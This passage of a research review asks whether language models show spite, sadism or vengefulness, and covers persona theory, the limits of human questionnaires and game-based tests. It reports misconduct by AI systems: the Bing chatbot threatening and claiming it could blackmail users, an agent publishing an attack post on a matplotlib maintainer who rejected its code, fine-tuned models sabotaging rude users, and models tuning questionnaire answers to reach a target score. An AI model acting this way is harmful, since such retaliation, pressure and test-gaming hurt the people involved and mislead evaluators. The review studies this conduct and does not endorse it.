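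The fine-tuned models had also become less useful in general because they had learned to give very short answers. This would make them hard to test in longer tasks, where a model has more chances to act on a malicious disposition.

### Why personas might stop mattering

The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies personas to learn how malicious traits arise. Its earlier research was mostly about suffering that results from conflict between AI systems. According to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the center now also considers systems that want to create suffering for other reasons, which makes spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness more important.

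*A Case for Model Persona Research* gives several reasons why research on personas might fail. One is that optimization could override a persona's traits. A perfectly rational system would do whatever best achieved its goals, without habits left over from human characters. And if a trait helps with almost any goal, enough training would produce it whichever persona the developers started with.

If this objection is right, heavy training for success should tend to remove spite, because harming oneself to hurt others is usually wasteful. But spite can help a system succeed when systems compete for relative scores or gain from a reputation for revenge. The same training could then produce spite even in a model trained on no text about spiteful people. In that case, human text would not be the cause of the spite or a guide to it.

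Another objection is that very advanced systems could have alien personas, with traits and concepts unlike those of any human. Findings about which traits go together in people, or in stories about people, might then not apply to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would make the idea of a persona useless, and points out that the personas of current models resemble human ones. It also accepts that "persona" may be the wrong concept, and describes its research as a bet that the first powerful systems will be fairly similar to today's.

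Marks and colleagues are also unsure how long their account will hold. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could give models goals that don't belong to any persona, though their impression was that the account had not become less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training.

### Which parts have a counterpart

Even if human text shapes a model's persona, some parts of spite, sadism and vengefulness cannot carry over, because they depend on a body, a memory or something to lose.

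| Part | Is there a counterpart in a language model? |
|---|---|
| Bearing a cost | In form, yes; whether the model really loses anything is often unknown |
| Tracking the victim's pain | Yes |
| Pleasure | Partly, as a pattern that influences choices; whether the model feels anything is unknown |
| Remembered grievance | Yes within a conversation; none between conversations unless the system has a memory |
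| Justifying beliefs | Yes, as views that a model states and that affect its answers; their role in causing harm is unknown |

Language models can make the same costly choices as people in games. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies, models rejected low offers in the ultimatum game unless instructed to be purely rational, though how closely they resembled people depended on the model and the prompt. Unlike a person, a model has no use for the money it gives up, and it may simply be imitating the human players described in its training data.

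A model makes a real sacrifice only if it gives up something it otherwise pursues. This might be progress on an assigned task or time spent on an activity that the model reliably chooses over others. A test of spite would be more convincing if the model had to give up one of these instead of imaginary dollars.

**Tracking the victim's pain.** The evidence for a counterpart in language models is strongest here. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When they raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a potentially fatal 8,000 milligrams, the model's pattern for "terrified" became more active, although the user still sounded happy. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models encode emotion as well before fine-tuning as after, so they apparently learn this in pretraining.

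The ability to tell whether people are suffering is not in itself a sign of sadism. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it seems to serve kindness. The model's pattern for "loving" became more active just before it replied to a range of messages, including one that called its last answer useless. But a model that wanted people to suffer would already have this ability.

**Pleasure.** Sofroniew and colleagues also had the model choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity from those choices, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. Activities that activated the model's "blissful" pattern tended to score higher, and those that activated its "hostile" pattern tended to score lower. Artificially strengthening the "blissful" pattern raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, while strengthening the "hostile" one lowered it by 303. So something in the model makes options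 more attractive, which is part of what pleasure does in people.

In this model, the effect worked against cruelty. Helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583, compared with 1,374 for formatting spreadsheets and 2,465 for being trusted with something important. In a sadistic model, harmful activities would have to activate the pleasant patterns and score higher for that reason.

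Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these patterns don't show that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that the patterns change what the model writes but don't reorganise its attention, motivation and speed of decision the way emotions do in animals. Another difference is that a sadist who enjoys hurting someone becomes more likely to do it again. A finished model can't normally form habits this way, because using it doesn't change its adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the developer's scores reinforce behaviour as pleasure does for the sadist, so a model would come to do harm more often only if harm earned high scores.

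**Remembered grievance.** People can resent an insult for years. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, only patterns tied to the passage it was reading or writing. But the model can look back at the whole conversation, so an insult can keep affecting its replies. In the story experiments, a model that began to sabotage a rude user kept doing so for the rest of the conversation. The effect ends with the conversation unless the developer has given the system a memory, such as notes it reads next time.

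A model that can see how others behaved may not react to it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a repeated public goods game and showed them what the other players had contributed. People tend to contribute less over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, regardless of model size. Teo concludes that the models don't update their beliefs about the other players during a game. Such a player would be unlikely to hold a grudge, but the study didn't directly test revenge, and it used older models from a single family.

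Apparent retaliation can also have another cause. *Story Imprinting* reports that another model, Kimi-K2.6, sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users without any special training. A reading of some of the conversations suggested that the model took the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safe advice and reversed that advice to please the user rather than to take revenge.

**Justifying beliefs.** People with dark traits often hold beliefs that seem to excuse the harm they do, such as that their victims deserve it. A model can also pick up moral views from stories. In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, characters argued over whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. When the characters who favoured future generations had links to elite universities, 55% of the fine-tuned model's answers favoured future generations, compared with 28% when the researchers assigned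 the universities at random. Stories in which admirable characters argue that wrongdoers deserve to suffer might shift a model towards retributivism in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

It isn't clear that a model needs beliefs that excuse harm in order to do it. People usually want to see themselves as decent, so they look for excuses. The models that Weckauff and colleagues describe gave harmful answers and still identified as aligned, and they may have had no belief that reconciled the two.

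## Giving human questionnaires to language models

An easy way to look for spite, sadism or vengefulness in a language model is to give it a questionnaire that psychologists use on people. Few researchers have done this. Shao, Tao and colleagues gave nine models the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale and six other questionnaires in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026). Each model answered every questionnaire five times in English and five times in Chinese. Most scored low on sadism. In *AI Psychometrics* (2024), Pellert, Lechner and colleagues gave a dark tetrad questionnaire to several older models, which classify text rather than hold conversations. Most scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 on all four traits, including sadism.

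No published study seems to have given a language model the Spitefulness Scale or the Vengeance Scale. *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (2022) used the closest questionnaire for revenge, the Short Dark Triad, whose psychopathy subscale includes the statement "Payback needs to be quick and nasty".

### When two scores mean the same thing

A low sadism score is some evidence that a person isn't sadistic. Whether it is also evidence about a model depends on the test's construct validity for models, meaning how well it measures the trait it is meant to measure. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) explains how to check this. Scores should be consistent, correlate strongly with other tests of the same trait and only weakly with tests of unrelated traits, and correlate with the outcomes that the trait should affect.

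Passing these checks with people isn't enough, because the questionnaire also has to work the same way in models. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Suppose that people's answers to a statement depend on the trait like this:

average answer = starting point + slope × trait

The statement is invariant if the starting point and the slope are the same for models as for people. Suppose spitefulness runs from 0 to 10 and people's average answer is 1 + 0.4 × spitefulness, so that it runs from 1 to 5. A model trained to reject any statement in favour of violence might have a slope of zero and answer 1 however spiteful it was. An answer of 1 would then suggest that a person isn't spiteful, but it wouldn't be evidence of how spiteful the model is. If only the starting points differed, a one-point rise would indicate the same increase in spitefulness in both groups, but the same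 answer would indicate a different level of spitefulness in each.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers routinely check for invariance when they move a test from one group of people to another. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed for AI, gives an example of a personality test that fails this check. It concludes that either such a test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have personalities at all.

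### Rewriting the punch

One statement in the Spitefulness Scale is about being willing to take a punch so that someone the respondent dislikes gets two. It presupposes that the respondent has a body, feels pain and dislikes somebody. None of this may be true of a model, so its answer may only reflect what it has learned about how a person or an AI assistant should reply.

A version for an AI agent might read: "If another agent had obstructed my work, I would give up an hour of computing time to make it lose two." In the simple model of spite, agreeing still requires a weight below −0.5 on the other's payoff. But much else has changed:

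- Nearly everyone minds being punched, but an agent may have no use for the hour. If it needs the hour for a user's task, the user bears the loss too, and the agent might refuse out of loyalty to the user.
- The original doesn't say why the respondent dislikes the other person. The new version supplies a grievance, so it tests vengefulness as much as spite. Without the grievance, the agent would have no reason to single out its victim.
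- Taking computing time from an agent that gets in the way can look like good management, so a model might agree for strategic reasons. It is harder to see a punch that way.
- Researchers know how people answer the original statement, but they have no answers to the new one with which to compare a model's.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests. The items describe observable tendencies ("I tend to") rather than feelings ("I feel"). This works for caution or wordiness, but it would not work for sadism as psychologists define it, because a questionnaire without items about enjoyment can't distinguish a sadist from someone who is merely callous.

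### Evidence that the scores mean something

Serapio-García and colleagues make the best case for using human questionnaires. They gave 18 models two tests of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and 11 tests of related characteristics. Each model answered under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies. Under some of these combinations, some models' scores were reliable and valid by the standards psychologists apply to people. This was especially true of large models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers could also raise or lower a trait by adding adjectives to the prompt, which changed both the models' scores and the social media posts they wrote.

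However, the models were answering as the people in the biographies. The results show that a model can play many characters consistently, but not that it has a personality of its own when nobody has assigned it a character. A model that passed the same checks on a spite questionnaire would have shown that it can answer as spiteful people do.

Language models answer questionnaires in stable ways even though they have no biography. Shao and colleagues could identify which of their nine models had taken the tests about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing, using the answers and the pattern of unanswered questions. But stable answers need not come from the trait the questionnaire is named after.

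### Answering without regard to the statement

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, or to pick low numbers. Psychologists detect this by including statements that describe opposite traits. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool".

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a Big Five test with 300 statements and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with statements describing a trait tended to agree less with statements describing its opposite, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the other, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues estimate that this bias towards high or low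 answers accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 statements.

The Spitefulness Scale would be especially vulnerable, because agreement counts as spiteful on 15 of its 17 statements. A model that always answered 4 out of 5 would get 4 points for each of those 15 and, after reverse scoring, 2 points for each of the other two, an average of 3.8. A model that always answered 2 would average 2.2. The first model would look much more spiteful, although neither had responded to the content of the statements. If half the statements were reverse-scored, both models would average 3.

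An unbalanced scale can also look reliable when it isn't. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 tests, including questionnaires and gambling tasks. When almost all the questions in a test were scored in the same direction, models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a real trait. In balanced tests, the average was about zero. *An Examination of the Role of Inverted Dark Tetrad Items* reports that the original Short Dark Tetrad is unbalanced and presents a balanced version.

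The bias is a smaller problem in the most capable models. The ten proprietary models were about as biased as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, and it could be high partly because developers train models to have similar personalities, so the models differ in little besides bias.

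The wording and language of a question also affect the results. Contreras tested the same tendencies with statements to agree or disagree with and with scenarios that offered four responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. In Shao and colleagues' research, the models left 17% of questions unanswered in English but only 9% in Chinese. Fewer than 3.1% of answers to the sadism scale were missing, but the researchers asked up to five times and kept the first valid answer, so a model that refused four times and then chose a number counted as having answered.

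### Giving the answer that looks best

Balancing the statements doesn't help if a respondent picks whichever answer looks better. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to well-being. A single dimension explained 47% of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. Models at one end of it agreed more with statements about having an inner life and less with socially desirable ones. These two qualities of the statements, together with four others, accounted for only 22% of the differences in how closely individual statements were tied to the dimension.

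Agreeing with the item "Hurting people is exciting" means claiming to have a feeling, and a very undesirable one. A model might reject the item because it isn't sadistic, because it was trained to avoid claiming feelings, or because it was trained not to say undesirable things. It would get the same low score in each case.

The 2025 review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on the dark triad, while modern ones present themselves as agreeable and emotionally stable. Changes in training probably explain much of this difference. They may have made the models kinder, or only better at describing themselves as kind, and we can't tell which from the scores.

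Models can also recognise what a questionnaire measures and choose answers that produce a particular score. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Short Dark Triad. The models matched statements to the traits they measure almost perfectly. When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by only 0.11 points on average. The researchers take this as evidence that the questionnaires were in the training data. That is likely for famous ones, but a model could work out what "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" measures without having seen it before. Models could therefore still fake their answers to newly written statements, even though they couldn't have memorised them.

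### Do the answers predict behaviour?

The most important check is whether models behave as they describe themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' personality scores with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable made them rate themselves as much more agreeable but hardly changed how often they gave in to users. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links went in the expected direction, so some large models' self-descriptions may match their behaviour more closely.

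Perhaps the problem was that the questionnaires described human traits. Contreras tested this explanation with a questionnaire that covered only things language models do. The 25 models answered each question 30 times. They also responded to 20 ordinary user requests. Three AI judges and 151 people rated samples of these responses. The table shows the correlations.

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and AI ratings |
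|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

People and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' self-descriptions didn't match those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, each correlation is uncertain, but the average correlation of 0.09 has a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a strong link overall. The questionnaire had passed the usual reliability checks, so those checks can't replace observing what a model does. AI judges may not safely replace people either, because the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness matched the AI judges' ratings (0.53) much better than people's ratings.

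In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues found a similar gap with tests of sexism, racism and morality in 17 models. The scores were moderately reliable but did not match the models' behaviour, and in some cases correlated negatively with it.

The evidence on altruism is less clear. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) had 24 models rate their own altruism and then choose between selfish and generous options, such as keeping $100 or donating it. The models' ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum, but they chose the generous option only 65.6% of the time. Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap", but its size depends on how demanding the choices were, because it compares a position on a rating scale with a share of choices. The models were also advising an imaginary friend, not giving up anything themselves. The correlation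 between ratings and choices was 0.36, with a plausible range of −0.04 to 0.66, so the ratings may have predicted the choices fairly well or not at all.

None of these studies compared answers about spite, sadism or revenge with the models' behaviour. Contreras suggests that models describe themselves as careful, whether or not they are, because they are trained to treat caution as a virtue. If so, answers about cruelty should be even less informative, since developers have stronger reasons to train models to reject it.

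### How human self-reports compare

People also lie on questionnaires and deceive themselves, which may be why answers about retribution in Crockett and colleagues' study predicted so poorly who would punish in secret. Contreras cites research showing that people's descriptions of themselves best match how others describe them when a trait is easy to observe and neither good nor bad. Sadism is hard to observe and very bad, so even in people, we should trust a sadism score less than a talkativeness score.

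The human questionnaires have an advantage because researchers have checked some of them, including the Spitefulness Scale, against behaviour. The average link between people's sadism scores and aggression is no stronger than the link Andric estimated for altruism in models, but it is based on more than 22,000 people rather than 24 models.

A person can respond to an item like "I have hurt people for fun" by remembering what they have done, but a model usually has no record of its other conversations. Training may still give a model some knowledge of its own tendencies, though the evidence from models with emergent misalignment is mixed.

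### What the questionnaires are good for

A questionnaire can't currently show whether a model is sadistic, and comparing its score with a human average is likely to mislead. Comparing versions of the same model is more defensible, because if both tend to choose low numbers, that tendency can't explain a difference between them. Shao and colleagues also suggest using their tests to track models over time.

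Even then, the new version may differ in something other than the trait, such as its readiness to claim feelings. In Plisiecki and colleagues' research, two models from the Gemini 2.5 family were far apart on the dimension that combined inner life and social desirability. A change in the score is therefore a reason to investigate. A rise is more informative than a score that stays low, because developers train models to give benign answers, and a low score may only show that the model has learned to give them. If a new version starts agreeing that hurting people is exciting, its developer needs to explain what changed.

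For such comparisons, the developer should keep the instructions and settings the same, balance the statements, vary the order of the answers and record every refusal. It also has to keep the questionnaire out of the training data, because fine-tuning a model on benign answers can lower its score directly, as Lulla and colleagues showed.

Questionnaires are also a good source of ideas for other tests, because each statement describes a situation that might reveal a motive. For example, a researcher could adapt the Spitefulness Scale's statement about extra work by giving an AI agent, during a real task, the option to lengthen its own job in order to lengthen another agent's.

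## Testing for spite and revenge through behaviour

Behaviour is better evidence of a model's motives than a questionnaire, but one harmful choice proves little. Suppose a partner divides 10 points, keeping 8 and giving a model 2. The model can pay 1 of its points to remove 3 from the partner, and it does. In the simple model of spite, this requires a weight below −1/3 on the partner's payoff. But there are at least six possible explanations:

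- The model misread the rules, and perhaps thought it would receive the 3 points itself.
- It was playing a role that the prompt suggested, such as an angry participant in an experiment.
- It thought the aim was to win, and paying cuts the partner's lead from 6 points to 4.
- It wanted a fairer outcome.
- It wanted to deter the partner from being selfish next time.
- It wanted the partner to be worse off.

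Only the last is a spiteful preference, and it could be either vengefulness towards this partner or general spite towards anyone.

The role a prompt gives a model can have a large effect on its behaviour. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, a 2025 study, tested models in trust games, where one player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. When the prompt described the receivers as selfish, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7% and Bard returned 17%. When it described them as unselfish, the three returned between 37% and 50%.

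### A test that separates the explanations

An experimenter can vary whether the two players will meet again, whether the partner will find out about the lost points, and whether the partner or a computer chose the split. Combining these gives eight versions of the game. In a control version, the partner split the points equally. Every run should start a new conversation, so that how the model was treated in an earlier run doesn't affect its choices.

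The table shows four of these versions. In the last three, the players never meet again and the partner never finds out.

| Explanation | Partner took 8, will find out and meet the model again | Partner took 8 | Computer gave partner 8 | Partner split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Trying to win | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Wanting equal outcomes | Pays | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay |
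| Deterrence | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Vengefulness | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| General spite | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The other versions help test for deterrence. If the partner will find out about the punishment but never meet the model again, the model might still punish to protect others the partner deals with later. If they will meet again but the partner won't find out about the punishment, it can't deter anyone.

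A model would pay every time if it misread the game, was trying to win or was generally spiteful, so the experimenter needs further checks to tell these apart. To detect misreading, the experimenter can ask the model what each player would end up with. To rule out competition, the experimenter can tell the model that only its own total counts. A model that was only trying to win would then stop paying, but a spiteful one might not.

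Fairness is harder to separate from revenge, because a model might believe a selfish partner deserves to lose points. To tell them apart, the experimenter could have the partner cheat someone other than the model, as Crockett and colleagues did with people.

Role-playing isn't in the table because its predictions depend on the role. A model imitating people in published experiments might even punish in secret, as some of those people did. To check for role-playing, researchers can rewrite the game as a dispute over computing time or warehouse space and remove words like "punish". If the pattern changes with the wording, the model probably doesn't have a stable motive.

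Suppose a model pays to reduce its partner's earnings in 60% of runs when a selfish partner will find out and meet it again, 35% when a selfish partner will never know, 10% when a computer chose the unequal split, and 5% when the partner was fair. The drop from 60% to 35% suggests deterrence, and the drop from 35% to 10% suggests revenge or a belief about desert. Inequality would account for about 5 of the remaining 10 percentage points, and mistakes, competition and general spite for the other 5. With 100 runs of each version, the drop from 35% to 10% would be clear, but the drop from 10% to 5% could easily be chance.

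### Retaliation and betrayal

The largest of these studies of models in games, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), did not use a design like this. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten games were about cooperation, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

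Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how some of the models responded to their opponent's move in the previous round.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
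| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of the models that usually cooperated stopped when their opponent defected. This is a kind of retaliation, but not spite in the narrow sense, because defecting always earns the model more points in that round. A model might defect to punish its opponent, or only to avoid getting nothing if the opponent defects again.

Affonso calls three Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they cooperated less than 3% of the time after a defection. But these figures cover only the next round, and a grudge lasts longer. A player who copies the opponent's last move would never cooperate right after a defection, yet would cooperate again as soon as the opponent did. The label also depends on very few choices. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about 5 of 181 rounds that followed a defection, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Affonso doesn't call a grudge-holder, in about 8 of 179. To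 find grudges, researchers would need to measure how long a model keeps defecting after its opponent starts cooperating again.

Behaviour in the last round gives some evidence about deterrence, because the opponent can no longer punish a player afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine but never in round ten, the last round, so its cooperation seems to have depended on what its opponent could do next. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. We can't tell from these results whether either model would accept a loss to punish an opponent when punishment could achieve nothing.

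Cooperation rates sometimes differed greatly between models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Some comparisons are also unfair, because the nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy, while the others also played against one another.

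*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) staged a betrayal between two agents that repeatedly chose numbers, where a higher number was more aggressive. After the agents had settled on moderate numbers, the researchers made one jump to 5.625. The other moved to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its opponent dropped to 2.5. The researchers interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. The agent did give up a little profit by choosing 5, since by their formula its most profitable reply was about 4.7. But 5 is also the number two purely selfish players would settle on, so the agent may just have stopped expecting cooperation.

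*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put agents from 15 models into groups and had members of an agent's own group betray it for five rounds. Agents from 13 of the models responded by keeping 8 or 9 of their 10 points, rather than giving more to a rival group. Agents from 12 of the models also gave less to members of their own group who had not betrayed them. This could be displaced revenge, but an agent that had lost trust in the group would do the same.

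The researchers also tried to repair the relationship. For one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the agent's own group was later 2.3 if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 if the betrayers returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group reprimanded them. A reprimand might well satisfy an agent that wanted revenge, but it would also reassure an agent that didn't, because it shows that most of the group can be trusted.

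A test of revenge should let a model either withdraw or hurt someone, because the two are different. The Center for AI Safety's research roundup (2026) describes experiments in which models could use a tool to end unpleasant conversations. Researchers could give an insulted model that tool along with a way to harm the user that would also leave the model worse off. A model that ended the conversation would have shown that it wanted to avoid the user rather than take revenge.

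### Paying to punish

A model that refuses an unfair offer nominally loses points. Affonso's games included the ultimatum game and one in which an observer could pay to punish a selfish player. The article reports what the models offered but not how often they refused or punished. Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money, close to the human average of 40%.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports the lowest offers that four models would accept. A GPT model would accept as little as $1 in all 100 runs, and all the models but DeepSeek's would accept significantly less than people do. This suggests that most of these models were less willing than people to give up money to punish a proposer.

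Some models pay to punish on behalf of others. In two examples from *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), one player gave another $12 when a fair share would have been $15. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each paid $5 to punish this. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned deterring unfairness in later rounds. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that it wanted to enforce fairness and cited its "social responsibility score" of 2.73. That score apparently came from a character profile, so the model may have been acting the way it thought that character would.

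The choice that looks most like spite comes from *neuralFOMO* (2025), in which eight models chose between point allocations. Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score. The researchers call this spite, but they also report that the model explicitly put its relative position ahead of its own total, which a model that was only trying to win would also do.

People who punish generous players are sometimes retaliating for earlier punishment. Teo looked for this pattern in the Qwen models that played a public goods game. The punishment a model received in one round had almost no relationship to how much it punished in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). The models that punished generous players most were already doing so in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so that initial punishment could not have been revenge. Changes in wording also had a large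 effect on whom the models punished. Their behaviour therefore looks more like a response to the prompt than a stable vengeful or spiteful disposition.

### Bing's threats

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot to a limited number of Bing users. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got it to reveal its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. He later asked the chatbot what it thought of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. According to the transcript in Willison (2023), *Bing*, it searched the web for his name, found his posts about the rules, and called him a potential threat. It replied that its rules mattered more, but "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It also threatened to report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

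The chatbot gave answers like this more than once. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) quotes a similar but differently worded reply to von Hagen. It also reports that the chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail and ruin him, and then deleted the messages.

The reply to von Hagen resembles vengefulness because it refers to something he had done. But its threats were conditional, so even taken literally, they fit deterrence better than revenge. Von Hagen's question had also suggested the conflict between rules and harm. Some of the reply closely follows the leaked rules, including a promise to "perform a similar but harmless task" if he asked for harmful content. The sentence about harming him may therefore have been partly a garbled version of a rule about harmful requests.

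According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the chatbot gave strange replies because sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse it and because it sometimes copied the user's tone. The first explanation doesn't seem to fit von Hagen's exchange, which began with him introducing himself. *A Case for Model Persona Research* suggests that the threats came from the way models represent personas. That is compatible with role-playing, but a system playing a role can still be dangerous if it can carry out its threats. This chatbot could do little outside the chat window, so we can't tell whether it would have acted on its threats.

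### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Three years later, on February 11, 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had closed the agent's proposed code change because the task was meant for human contributors. The post accused him of gatekeeping, and the agent linked to it in a comment on the rejected change.

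The agent may not have acted alone. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the post appeared 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests automation. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted without the operator's direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote the post or prompted it by hand. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also urges caution, because people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

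If the agent did act alone, the evidence that it sought revenge is stronger than it was for Bing. The agent had a grievance, researched its target and did something that could hurt him. In its own account, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it called the post a "counterattack" and listed "Fight back" among its lessons.

But the same account lists plans that go beyond hurting Shambaugh. The agent planned to watch whether he backed down, consider appealing to other maintainers, and collect incidents to support a case for AI contributors' rights. Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. A public post could serve that purpose and revenge equally well.

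The agent may instead have been playing the character described in its instructions. According to The Shamblog, its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had been added, so the agent may have written some of that character itself.

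The agent later published an apology and made no further attacks, but it left the original post up. The apology doesn't show why the agent attacked either. An agent that only wanted its code accepted might apologise once the attack had backfired. So might an agent told to behave more professionally, as the operator says this one was.

Researchers could learn more by giving copies of such an agent the same rejection, with the maintainer still able to change the decision in some runs, and the decision final and the post visible only to the maintainer in others. If the agent attacked just as often when it had nothing to gain, revenge would be a better explanation. Further runs without the personality file would test whether the agent was role-playing. The original agent would be hard to reconstruct exactly because its operator had switched between models from several companies.

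### Recognised games, unreal money and stated reasons

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models refused more unfair offers when researchers steered them towards sadness or disgust, as sad or disgusted people do. The researchers suggest this may be because the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are so well documented in the training data. A model could refuse a low offer because its training data describes people doing so, or accept $1 because the data describes that as the rational choice.

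Hiding the name of a game may not stop a model from recognising it. Affonso labelled the choices in the prisoner's dilemma with neutral letters such as J and F, but the models still wrote about cooperating, defecting and "the dominant strategy", so they had evidently recognised the kind of game. Recognising a game is different from detecting that researchers are watching, but either could lead a model to give the answer it associates with experiments. Researchers can make this less likely by building the choice into an ordinary task with unfamiliar payoffs, though a capable model may still recognise the test.

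Another problem is that models, unlike people, usually lose nothing by giving up points. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could give up up to £0.40 of their own real money to reduce the bonus of someone who had used a language model. The experimenters told them that nobody would gain from it. A model that made the same choice would not show the same willingness to make a sacrifice.

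One check is to vary how many points a model must give up to take 3 from another player. If it gives up 5 as readily as 1, it probably isn't treating those points as a loss. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports in its title that models "prioritise emotion over cost in fairness enforcement", and this indifference to points might partly explain that finding.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its choice. In Affonso's study, the reasoning sometimes matched the behaviour. The Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation for nine rounds, then about strategy and defection in the tenth, when they stopped cooperating. But a model could also write about fairness just because people justify punishment that way.

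*From Apology to Action* (2026) examines whether a model's stated reason for apologising fits its next move, without trying to decide whether the apology is sincere. Researchers could test explanations of punishment in the same way. GPT-4o wrote that it was punishing to encourage fairness in future rounds, so they could tell it that there will be no more rounds. If it still punished, deterrence would not be the whole explanation.

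## What training can encourage or prevent

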